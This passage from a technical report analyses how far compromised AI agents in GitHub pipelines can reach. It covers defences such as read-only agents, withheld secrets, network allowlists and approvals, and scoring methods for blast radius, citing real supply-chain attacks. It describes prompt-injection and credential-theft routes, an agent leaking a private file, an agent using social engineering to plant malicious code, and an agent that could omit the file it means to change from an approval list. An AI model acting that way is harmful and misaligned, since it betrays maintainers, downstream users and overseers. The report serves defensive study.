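An analyst can find such credentials by giving each one its own node and connecting it to every barrier it satisfies. The analyst then assumes each credential is stolen in turn and checks which barriers still stand. Very few would have stood after the theft of aqua-bot's token. The attacker opened an ordinary pull request to make trivy-action install the malicious version, and it never merged. But the same token could move the tags directly, so pull request review protected only one branch of an OR node.

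### Read-only agents and separate writes

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows assuming that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read the repository but can't write to it. To post a comment or propose a change, it files a request, which the system holds until the agent has finished.

A series of checks then compares each requested change with a list of types the maintainer has approved, limits the number of requests (to three pull requests per run, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted content such as links. A separate job with its own permissions carries out the requests that pass.

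Giving the write token to a separate job removes the edge from the agent to that token. It also blocks many routes through triggers, since the agent can't push a commit or add a label on its own. The agent can still influence the separate job through its requests, but the maintainer has decided in advance which requests are allowed.

GitHub explains the design in detail but reports no attack tests of it. The Noma Labs test described earlier shows one gap, in which the agent disclosed a private file in a public comment. Limiting the kinds of writes an agent can make doesn't limit what it can disclose through a permitted write, so the blast radius still includes everything the agent can read.

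Configuration also matters a great deal. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some requests can merge pull requests automatically, so a change can be merged without anyone seeing it. The GitHub overview adds that custom steps need a separate security review. One of the checks before a write uses AI to detect threats. RELAY-1 gives reason not to rely on that check alone, because its agents often noticed a harmful change and let it through.

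The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Because the system holds every write until the agent exits, an agent can't open a pull request, see the tests fail and fix the change in the same run. This hardly matters for triage, but it is a significant limitation for a coding agent.

### Keeping secrets away from untrusted text

A read-only agent can still do serious damage if it can read a secret. GitHub's design therefore keeps even the key to the language model out of the agent's container. A separate program holds the key and forwards the agent's requests to the model, and another does the same for outside tools. A compromised agent can misuse those services while it runs, but it can't copy their keys and use them later.

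GitHub calls restricting a coding agent's file access "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because the agent needs compilers, scripts and other files from the runner. GitHub lets the agent read most of the runner's files but hides selected locations. This avoids rebuilding the whole environment for the agent, but the agent can still read a secret stored somewhere nobody thought to hide.

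Hamsen and colleagues give a simpler example for ordinary workflows, in which an agent labels pull requests. The agent can read only one file, which contains the pull request's title, and write its answer to only one other. A later step rejects anything except three permitted labels, and only the final step receives the token that applies them. An attacker who controls the agent can choose the wrong label but can't pass instructions to a script. This check addresses the most common route that Wang and colleagues found.

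This separation is weaker than GitHub's, however, because steps in the same job share a machine. Datadog's example therefore relies on the agent being unable to open other files. If the agent had a shell, the maintainer would need to put the token in a separate job.

Projects can also keep strangers' text away from the agent. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, agentic workflows that start on pull requests ignore those from forks unless the maintainer allows them. This removes the easiest way in for an outsider, but it also leaves outside contributors without automated review, even though maintainers know least about their changes.

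### Separate caches, runners and build systems

Withholding secrets from the agent's job would not have protected Cline, because the path to the release workflow ran through a shared cache. Giving the release workflow its own cache, or none, closes that path. Releases then take longer, because the release job has to download and build files that the shared cache would have supplied. Most projects release far less often than they test, so this is probably one of the less burdensome protections available.

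The separation has to include credentials as well, because the tokens in Cline's nightly workflow could also publish production versions.

Using a fresh runner for each job leaves fewer old secrets to steal, but it doesn't protect the secrets that the current job loads. On GitHub's own runners, which start fresh, the malicious trivy-action took secrets from the memory of the program running the job. On runners that companies maintained themselves, it searched more than 50 locations for stored credentials. The current job's secrets were exposed on both kinds of runner.

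Aqua's commercial product is the clearest case of separation working. Aqua builds it outside GitHub, and it shares no repositories, pipelines, secrets or signing systems with the open-source project. Aqua also delays adopting new open-source versions and reviews them first. The company reports no sign that the attack reached the commercial product.

These measures block different routes. Separate systems prevented the stolen token from working on the commercial pipeline, while the delay and review kept the malicious version from arriving as an ordinary update. A company that duplicated its build system but adopted every update at once would have blocked only the first. The drawbacks are that Aqua has to run two pipelines and its customers wait longer for improvements. The finding comes from Aqua, which sells the product, though it hired an outside firm, Sygnia, to help investigate.

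### Narrow, short-lived identities

Few open-source projects have the resources to run a second pipeline, but they can limit what each credential can do. Datadog built a system that issues short-lived GitHub credentials to a workflow when it runs, with only the permissions that workflow needs. Datadog also removed unused secrets from thousands of repositories.

If credentials expire quickly, an attacker can't steal one now and use it later. At Trivy, almost 12 hours passed between the malicious pull request and the first known misuse of the token, and another 20 days passed before the malicious release. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by then. Trivy would also have had fewer credentials to replace after the break-in, and so less chance of missing one.

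Automated attackers may act before a token expires. Hackerbot-claw pushed its commit to Datadog's repository within two minutes of running its code, soon enough that even a very short-lived token would still have worked. Against an attacker that fast, limiting a token's permissions matters more than shortening its lifetime.

The added work is mostly administrative, since someone has to decide and record which credentials each workflow may request. The attacks on trusted publishing showed that a workflow's permission to request credentials outlasts any one credential, so an attacker who can keep running code in an approved workflow can keep requesting new ones.

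### Outbound network limits

An attacker who reads a secret on a runner still has to send it to an outside address. GitHub notes that ordinary workflows can contact any internet address by default, while its agentic workflows can contact only addresses on an approved list. Such a list can also stop a job from downloading malicious code.

In the Trivy attack, the poisoned release workflow downloaded code from an address that looked like Aqua's but had two letters swapped, and the malware later sent stolen secrets to the same address. A list of approved addresses would have blocked both connections, even though a person reading the logs could easily overlook the misspelling.

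A network limit alone would not have contained trivy-action's malware. If the malware couldn't reach the outside address, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and upload the secrets there, and a pipeline that runs on GitHub can hardly block GitHub. But this fallback required a broader token than the one GitHub issues to each job, so a workflow with both a network limit and only the standard token would have stopped both methods. The HashiCorp attacker got around network limits in a different way, by putting secrets in build artifacts and logs.

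Maintaining the list of approved addresses takes work, because a new package source or test service can break the build until someone approves it. Teams may then be tempted to approve broad categories of addresses, which can include sites that accept uploads from anyone. A compromised agent could send stolen data to those sites.

### Protected branches and tags

Branch rules would have done little to prevent the malicious Trivy release because, as ramimac explains, the attacker pushed a new version tag that pointed to a commit outside every branch. The tag started the release workflow without any merge or review. If tags can start a release, a project has to restrict who may create them as strictly as it restricts changes to the main branch, and Datadog's rules covered both.

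An attacker can also spread malicious code by moving an existing tag. Users of trivy-action who referred to a version by its tag began running malicious code without changing anything in their own projects. GitHub's immutable releases are meant to prevent this by locking a version once it is published. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* points out that the only tag that survived belonged to an immutable release, and argues that if all the tags had been immutable, the attacker would have had "nothing useful to do" with the stolen credentials.

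Making existing versions immutable would not have stopped the whole attack, because the attacker also published a new version of Trivy. It is also unclear whether immutability saved the tag that survived. Aqua's account says in one place that it did, and in another that the attacker left the tag alone because it already pointed to the commit on which the malicious versions were based. Aqua also found that GitHub displayed "Immutable" badges beside the poisoned tags, possibly because the attacker had changed the tags and then published them as immutable releases, which would have preserved the malicious versions.

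Users can protect themselves by referring to an exact commit instead of a tag, because a commit's contents can't change. They then have to update that reference to receive security fixes. They also need to check the commit itself. The attacker's altered release workflow referred to a component by its exact commit, which looked like good practice, but that commit was malicious.

### Human approval

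If a person must approve a change, a stolen token alone may not be enough to get it accepted. This protection is lost if the compromised component can approve changes itself, so Datadog doesn't let any workflow do this. It is also weaker if the attacker can deceive the reviewer. SC Media reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created accounts and used social engineering to try to get malicious code into open-source projects.

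Homebrew, which distributes software for Mac and Linux computers, accepted the malicious version of Trivy without human review. Its bot proposed the update soon after the release. Automated tests passed on six platforms, and the change merged about 90 minutes later. The tests checked that the program worked, and it did, because the malware ran alongside the real scanner.

Automated review can help people focus on the few changes that need attention. Datadog's AI reviewer flagged hackerbot-claw's first pull request within seconds. On a test set of several hundred changes, Datadog reports a false-positive rate of 0.03% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless changes, so these figures imply that the reviewer caught at least 87% of the harmful ones. If real changes resemble the test set, roughly 10,000 pull requests a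 week would produce about three false alarms. That is a light burden, but the attacks the reviewer misses could still be serious. In the February attack, an alert within seconds didn't stop the workflow from running the attacker's code, so the other limits still mattered.

### When the approved file is unchanged

Approval can also fail when the reviewer does everything right. Suppose a maintainer approves a deployment workflow, a short file that runs a program that reads dozens of other files defining the cloud accounts and permissions to create. If someone changes one of those other files after the approval, the deployment does something different even though the approved file is the same.

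Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often an approved file's result could change while the file itself stayed the same. He selected 20 public repositories in which an approvable file, usually a workflow, relied on other files, and identified every file that determined the result. Of the 5,251 commits in their histories, 542 changed at least one of these files, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged.

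The table shows what different kinds of approval would have required over those commits.

| What the approval covers | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every repository file the run is set to read | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository at one commit | 5,251 | 0 |

If each approval had covered every relevant file, about one commit in ten would have required a new approval, roughly twice as many as when checking the approved file alone. Approving a whole commit is simpler and safer for a single release, because the pipeline can run exactly that commit. But this method can't support a standing approval, such as permission for an agent to repeat a deployment command for several weeks.

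These commits were normal development, not attacks, and Hossen chose repositories where the problem could occur, so 54.6% isn't an estimate for all projects. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296 missed changes, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. But two demonstrations on local copies show that the gap can matter. In both, a check on the approved file accepted the change. One change, an edit outside the approved workflow, gave a cloud account permission to write to a storage area. The other altered one line and reduced the number of approvers required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

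Listing the right files is the difficult part. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to create approval records, and 59 of the 62 records covered every relevant file. Two of Claude Code's records for a cloud deployment omitted all 42 files that described what to deploy, yet they looked as valid as the others. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that the approval system can check, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs. Otherwise, an agent that writes the approval list could leave out the file it intends to change.

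The trivy-action attack exploited the same kind of gap on a large scale. Attackers replaced the code behind a tag, while the workflows that relied on the tag stayed the same. Hossen's method would not have detected this because it covers only files in the project's own repository. A project would also have to pin outside components to exact commits.

### Several keys for one release

Requiring several people or keys to authorise a release should limit the harm if one is compromised. In 2010, Samuel and colleagues proposed a software update system that accepts a release only if a minimum number of keyholders, such as two out of three, have signed it.

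Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three keys has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent. The chance that an attacker gets at least two is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each of three keys, the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. But if all three keys are in one secret store, and the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into it, the chance is 5% again. Trivy's release workflow held credentials for several registries as well as a signing key, but keeping these separate gave no protection against someone who controlled the workflow. At LiteLLM, the attacker satisfied a two-person rule with two stolen tokens and could have removed the rule with a third.

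Requiring more than one key for a release doesn't have to make releases slower. If each of three keyholders has an independent 80% chance of being available within an hour, the chance that at least two are available is about 90%, compared with 80% for one particular person. The chance that all three are available is only 51%. A small group in which any two can approve a release may be safer and faster than a single release manager, provided that the keys are kept on separate devices and each approver checks the release.

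### Provenance and process evidence

Provenance records help users reject a package that didn't come from the expected pipeline, such as one that an attacker uploaded from another machine with a stolen publishing token. The records protect users only if someone checks them. The best-known framework for provenance records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts).

As the Red Hat attack showed, provenance doesn't help if the attacker controls the genuine pipeline. ramimac describes a later attack in which TeamPCP, the group linked to the March release of Trivy, used a poisoned cache and a misconfigured trigger to run code inside a release pipeline. The pipeline then issued valid SLSA records for malicious packages, so reports that the attackers had forged the records were misleading.

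Kainan and Hershman point out that a provenance record can show the commit and the build, but not which agent sessions produced the commit, what tools they used or whether a person reviewed the work. They propose a signed record that links each session to the resulting commit. A release gate would block any commit whose record was missing or broke the project's rules.

Such a record would be most useful after an incident. If a tool turned out to be malicious, investigators could find every session that had used it and every commit those sessions affected. The record would not detect the attack, and a valid signature would not prove that the record was complete. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but do not report running it, so there is no evidence yet of how much harm it would prevent or how often it would block legitimate work.

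Small configuration errors could defeat the evidence gate. GitHub lets a change proceed if a required check is reported as skipped, so an attacker might only need to cause the evidence check to be skipped. The gate therefore has to treat missing evidence as a failure. The logs and signing key have to be outside the agent's reach, and the logs have to survive incident response. At Trivy, the cleanup removed the record of the malicious release run, so investigators used a related documentation run to establish when it ran.

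### What approvals cost

Approvals take time, and too many lead to approval fatigue. Requiring approval is easiest to justify for steps that are hard to reverse. A maintainer can remove a wrong label in seconds, but can't recall a secret that malware has already sent from a user's machine.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project publishes 100 releases a year and each approval takes 15 minutes, so approvals take 25 hours a year. If they lower the annual chance of a malicious release by one percentage point, they save more time than they take when a malicious release would cause over 2,500 hours of work (25 ÷ 0.01). If a quarter of the 10,000 workflows that refer to trivy-action each needed an hour of cleanup, that would add up to 2,500 hours. However, users would do most of that cleanup, so a volunteer project whose maintainers do all the approving could reasonably decide that approvals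 take too much time, even when they would save everyone else a great deal of work.

Waiting before installing new versions can achieve some of the same benefit with less effort. The malicious version of Trivy was available for a little over three hours, so users who waited a day would have avoided it. Homebrew merged its update about an hour before Trivy's team identified the attack. But a delay works only if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime, and it also postpones urgent security fixes. It wouldn't have protected people who used trivy-action's old tags, because the attacker changed versions that were already years old.

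## How reach becomes a number, and how far to trust it

A project that can't implement every defence needs a way to measure reach so it can choose the ones that reduce the blast radius most. Researchers don't agree on a measure. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines blast radius as the greatest distance between any two actions an agent can take. An agent with only one possible action therefore has a direct radius of zero, even if that action is releasing a package to millions of users. Most other measures start from the assets an attacker can reach and differ in what they add.

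### From a count to an expected loss

The simplest measure is the share of assets that a compromised component can reach. *MemSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect poisoned instructions in an agent's memory, calculates this share for each operation it examines:

attack radius = components affected ÷ all components

The affected components are the ones named in the operation and everything that depends on them, directly or indirectly. The search stops at a set depth, so it leaves out components connected only by longer chains of dependencies.

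A share treats an issue label and a publishing right as equals. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, avoid this by giving each service v a weight w(v) for the harm its loss would cause:

weighted reach of x = sum of w(v) over every service v reachable from x

They study companies whose services issue credentials to one another. They don't cover AI agents, and they exclude software supply-chain compromise, but the same sum can be calculated on a graph of a pipeline.

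Suppose, with invented figures, that a compromised triage agent can reach four of a project's ten assets.

| Asset | Loss | Chance of reaching it from the agent | Loss × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue labels | $1,000 | 1.0 | $1,000 |
| Build cache | $2,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 |
| Staging server | $7,000 | 0.2 | $1,400 |
| Publishing right | $90,000 | 0.1 | $9,000 |

The share is 40% and the weighted reach is $100,000. A second design might let the agent reach six assets worth $20,000 in total, but not the publishing right. This design looks worse by count but much better by value.

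The last column adds up to $12,400, the average loss once the agent is compromised. If the chance of a compromise is 5% a year, the expected loss is $620 a year. Closing the route to the publishing right would remove $450 of this (0.05 × $9,000), so on these figures closing it is worth at most $450 a year to the project. That limit ignores the harm to downstream users unless the $90,000 includes it.

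Each kind of number needs more inputs than the one before, except for severity scores, which describe a single flaw.

| Measure | Formula | Inputs | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or share | Reachable assets, or reachable ÷ all | A graph of what leads to what | Whether removing a permission shrinks the reach |
| Weighted reach | Sum of the values of reachable assets | The graph and a value for each asset | Which asset to separate from the agent first |
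| Probability of reaching a target | AND and OR rules along the routes | The graph and a chance for each step | Which route to that target to close first |
| Expected loss | Chance of compromise × sum of (chance of reaching each asset × its loss) | All of the above and the chance of compromise in a set period | How much to spend on a defence |
| Severity score | CVSS or a variant of it | Ratings of one flaw | Which flaw to fix first |

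### Scoring a whole organisation

An organisation has many components that an attacker might compromise first. Taipale and Lainio score all of them together by multiplying each component's chance of compromise, p(x), by its weighted reach, and adding up the results:

score = sum of p(x) × weighted reach of x

Designs do better under the formula when the components most likely to be compromised control little of value. An agent that reads issues filed by strangers, for example, should control little.

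This sum counts a service once for every component that leads to it. Suppose a service is worth 100 points and an attacker can reach it from either of two agents, each with a 0.1 chance of compromise. The sum is 20. The exact figure is 100 × (1 − 0.9²) = 19 if the agents are compromised independently, and 10 if they are always compromised together. If each agent has a 0.5 chance of compromise, the sum is 100, and the exact figure is 75 in the independent case and 50 in the other.

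The sum never falls below the exact figure, so it is a safe estimate for a single design, but it can rank two designs in the wrong order. If the alternative to the two agents is a single agent with a 0.15 chance of compromise, the sum is 20 for the two agents and 15 for the single agent, which makes the single agent look better. But if the two agents run on the same model and always fail together, their exact figure is 10, so they are the better choice. Taipale and Lainio recommend recalculating with an explicit model of how failures depend on each other when the probabilities are large or strongly linked. They don't estimate the probabilities, so the analyst has to supply them for a chosen period, such as the time it takes to detect a theft.

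### Cascade impact scope

Some measures rate a single action just before an agent takes it. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, a survey of agent authorisation, propose this formula for the risk of an action:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, cascade impact scope)

Confidentiality rates how sensitive the data is, and irreversibility rates how hard the action is to undo. Cascade impact scope rates the action's potential blast radius. An action that affects only one user's session rates low, and one that can change a whole system's configuration or affect many customers rates high. These three ratings cover only impact, and a separate trust score for the agent's information and plan accounts for likelihood. The system divides trust by risk and uses the result to decide whether to allow the action, ask a person or block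 it.

In one case study, a phone agent buying tickets tapped the screen so fast that other companies' apps mistook its user for a bot and froze the account. Shi and colleagues rate trust in the agent's instructions at 1.0, in its purpose at 0.9 and in its unnaturally fast plan at 0.2, and they rate the action's risk at 0.9. Their formula gives (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2, so the system would have blocked the taps. They chose these ratings knowing how the case ended, so the case illustrates the formula but doesn't test it.

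Taking the maximum prevents a low rating from hiding a high one, but it discards information. An action rated 0.9 for confidentiality and 0.2 for scope gets the same risk score as one rated 0.9 for both, so reducing the second action's scope would not lower its score. The survey also leaves the scope rating to other methods, such as counting the resources a user can reach in a graph of permissions. Its list of benchmarks includes one for irreversibility but none for scope.

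Shi and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. They prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But the proof is about predicting behaviour, and an analyst who assumes the worst behaviour can still put an upper limit on reach, since an agent can't use a credential it has no way to obtain.

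### Severity scores

CVSS scores a software flaw from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 rates how easy the flaw is to exploit and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in "subsequent" systems beyond it. The ratings for subsequent systems are the closest CVSS comes to measuring blast radius, but each is only none, low or high, so serious harm to one other machine can get the same rating as serious harm to a thousand.

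OWASP adapts CVSS to agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), version 0.8 of which came out in March 2026. An assessor rates ten traits of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, the power of its tools, long-term memory, links to other agents and the ability to change identity. The traits raise the score by part of the distance between the CVSS score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of traits ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

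AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

One of OWASP's examples is an online assistant whose goals an attacker gradually shifts through conversation. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, which is low. The traits add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the final score is 7.1, which is high. When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because patching the flaw will achieve little.

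The score is less useful for telling risks apart. The CVSS scores of OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four severity bands. After the uplift, with no mitigation, seven of the ten are critical and the other three are high. The uplift also depends on how far the CVSS score is below 10. A very powerful agent, with traits adding up to 9, would add 6.9 points to a flaw that starts at 2.1 but only 0.5 to one that starts at 9.4.

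The severity rating also depends on the formula's constants. Strong defences multiply the score by the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, so even a flaw with the maximum score of 10 drops to 6.7, which is medium. If that factor were 0.70, the flaw would stay high. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. It also warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. Teams should therefore compare severity bands and never average scores. However, the formula itself adds and multiplies CVSS scores, which is hard to justify for ordinal scores.

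A severity score can't measure an organisation's blast radius, because the score describes one flaw and the blast radius depends on everything an attacker can reach through it. A critical flaw in an agent that can only add labels may matter less than a medium one in an agent that can publish. The AIVSS rating for tools captures some of this difference, but any broad access to cloud systems or pipelines gets the maximum of 1, whether the pipeline serves ten users or ten million. Some attacks also involve no flaw to score. LiteLLM's attacker used a valid key and a valid owner token, and HashiCorp's attacker used accounts that were allowed to push code.

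### What is different about agents

Five features of agents complicate these measures. Their behaviour varies from run to run, they act on delegated authority, they work fast, many of them share a model, and their permissions may change with the task.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, designs a measure around delegation. A user gives a task to one agent, which may pass parts of it to others. Each agent in the chain gets only the resources that both its predecessor and its own role allow. Every resource has a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage it could do, and the chain has a budget that its actions use up:

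maximum blast radius = permitted resources whose weight is no more than the remaining budget

Suppose a lead agent is allowed to use documentation (weight 0.1), a staging server (0.3) and a release job (0.8), and has a budget of 0.9. All three are within its blast radius. It uses 0.2 of the budget, then delegates to an agent whose role allows the documentation and the release job. The remaining budget of 0.7 is less than the release job's weight, so the second agent can reach only the documentation.

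Muruaga proves that the blast radius cannot grow from one agent to the next, because each agent's list of resources is a subset of the previous agent's and the remaining budget never increases. The proof requires that a system outside the agents tracks spending and that each agent's total includes what its predecessors have spent.

The guarantee covers only the resources an agent may use directly. If one of them is permission to start a workflow, the proof doesn't cover the workflow's secrets, so whoever sets the weight has to account for them. The guarantee also rests on the assumption that attackers can't act across sessions, which a poisoned cache breaks.

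Muruaga tested the enforcement by inserting attack steps directly into an agent's run, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. Across AgentDojo's four environments, enforcement cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero. Attempts to manipulate data or settings still succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5%. Enforcement also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in the other.

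The table shows how far each measure accounts for the five features.

| Measure | Variable behaviour | Delegated authority | Speed | Shared models | Permissions that change by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | No | Only as harm to subsequent systems | No | No | No |
| AIVSS (OWASP) | Yes, one of the ten traits | Partly, through identity and links to other agents | No | No | Partly, through changes of identity |
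| Trust and risk ratio (Shi and colleagues) | Yes, through consistency checks | No separate term | Only in the phone case | No | Yes, it rates each action |
| Weighted credential reach (Taipale and Lainio) | No | Yes | Only through the chosen period | Only if the analyst supplies the dependence | Partly, by splitting one identity into several |
| Delegation limit (Muruaga) | Not needed, since it assumes the worst | Yes | No | No, it assumes one compromise | Yes |

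ATAG's score and CARI's share of compromised agents also reflect variable behaviour, since both use measured success rates.

The biggest gap in measures of reach is speed. A measure with no term for time gives the same result for an agent that needs a week to reach a release job and one that needs two minutes, although a team could stop only the slower one. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that the fastest attackers stole data four times as quickly in 2025 as before. That figure is about attackers who use AI, and the company sells security products, but a compromised agent can be just as quick.

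### When a ranking survives bad inputs

When an estimate multiplies uncertain inputs together, their uncertainties multiply too. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1% to 20% chance of being compromised in a year, that a compromised agent has a 5% to 50% chance of reaching a release, and that a malicious release would cost $1 million. The expected annual loss is then between 0.01 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $500 and 0.20 × 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. The first input is uncertain by a factor of 20 and the second by a factor of 10, so the result is uncertain by a factor of 200. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but even a much narrower range would be a poor basis for a budget.

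Suppose a second design gives the release workflow its own cache, which halves the agent's chance of reaching a release, whatever that chance is. The expected loss is then between $250 and $50,000. The two designs' ranges largely overlap, but the second design's expected loss is always half the first's, because both depend on the same unknown inputs, which cancel out in the comparison. More generally, a design that removes routes without adding any or making the remaining ones easier can't have a higher expected loss, whatever the values and probabilities.

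A third design keeps the shared cache and adds a filter that stops between 20% and 90% of attacks on the agent. This design is better than the separate cache if the filter stops more than half of them. A team can't tell which is better without measuring the filter, and the measured rate would depend heavily on the attacker, as Anthropic's tests with Shade showed. So a team can often rank two sets of permissions on weak evidence, but it usually can't rank a permission against a filter. Even a sound ranking depends on the graph containing the routes attackers would use.

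### Testing predictions against attackers

Very few studies have checked that assumption. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of a two-day exercise in 2012. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists attacked the networks of eight fictitious organisations, which had a total of 199 machines. MulVAL used the network's settings and the output of a commercial vulnerability scanner to predict which machines an outsider could fully control.

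| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers took full control | Attackers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had ruled out and only 8% of those it had marked as possible to compromise. They took over 20% of the machines overall, so picking machines at random would have predicted takeovers better than MulVAL did.

The two kinds of error deserve different weight. The 74 machines that survived may still have been vulnerable, since two teams with two days and only public tools can't try everything. The 34 were clearly mistakes, and they are more dangerous because they make the blast-radius estimate too small.

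All 34 missed attacks involved flaws that the scanner had not found. When Sommestad and Sandström added those flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted only seven more of the compromised machines. It still missed 27 because one of its rules assumed that a remote attack gives only an ordinary user's privileges, when these attacks gave full control. With both problems fixed, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks, but it also marked most of the surviving machines as vulnerable. A corrected graph may therefore work as an upper limit on reach while doing little to predict which assets an attacker will take.

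The result comes from one exercise, with unusually outdated software and simulated users who opened every attachment. Attackers also used a single missed flaw against 24 machines, so the errors were clustered. Pipelines run different software, but similar errors can occur there. For example, Hugging Face's misconfigured connector account could have misled an analyst in the same way as MulVAL's rule.

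More recent work often uses "validation" to mean something weaker. Baiardi and Sammartino (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense*, cite the lack of realistic data on intrusions and run thousands of simulated attacks on a model of the network instead. The simulation checks that the attacker has the privileges each step requires and gains only what the step should give. This can catch contradictions in the graph but not routes missing from the model, and the simulated success rates depend on the probabilities that the analysts put in.

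No published study appears to have predicted a pipeline agent's reach and then compared the prediction with a real intrusion. The closest evidence comes from *GitInject*, which compared simulators with live GitHub runners and found that the simulators missed most of the attacks that worked. Analysts can use the incidents at Cline, LiteLLM and Hugging Face to check whether a graph can represent a known route, but not to test its predictions, because they already know the route when they draw the graph.

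### Tools that map GitHub permissions

An analyst can map GitHub access with BloodHound, a tool for finding attack paths in company networks, instead of drawing the graph by hand. BloodHound gained a GitHub extension in March 2026. According to SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), it maps users, teams, repositories, branch rules, workflows, secrets and tokens, along with the trust relationships that let a workflow log in to a cloud service. The analyst can then query who can actually change an important branch, who can get at a secret, or which GitHub accounts can reach a company's cloud. The extension also works with BloodHound's community edition, according to SpecterOps' documentation.

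SpecterOps illustrates the need with an intrusion that Google reported. The attackers started with access to a GitHub account and took a second token from a stored secret. They used that token to assume a role in the victim's Amazon cloud through the trust between the two services, and reached its production systems. Each permission might have passed a review on its own, but together they gave the attackers a route to production. The extension maps paths of this kind, although it did not predict this one.

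To estimate an agent's blast radius, an analyst could start from the account or token the agent uses and list the assets it can reach. The list wouldn't include probabilities or losses, and it might be incomplete. The objects SpecterOps lists don't include caches, which connected Cline's triage agent to its release workflow, and SpecterOps describes its research on GitHub attack paths as ongoing. Its announcement gives no figures on how many of the mapped paths work in practice.

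In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) report confirming a route that their company's path-mapping tool had flagged in OpenAI's Codex repository. The company, Depi, sells the tool, and one confirmed route doesn't show how often the tool's other warnings are right.
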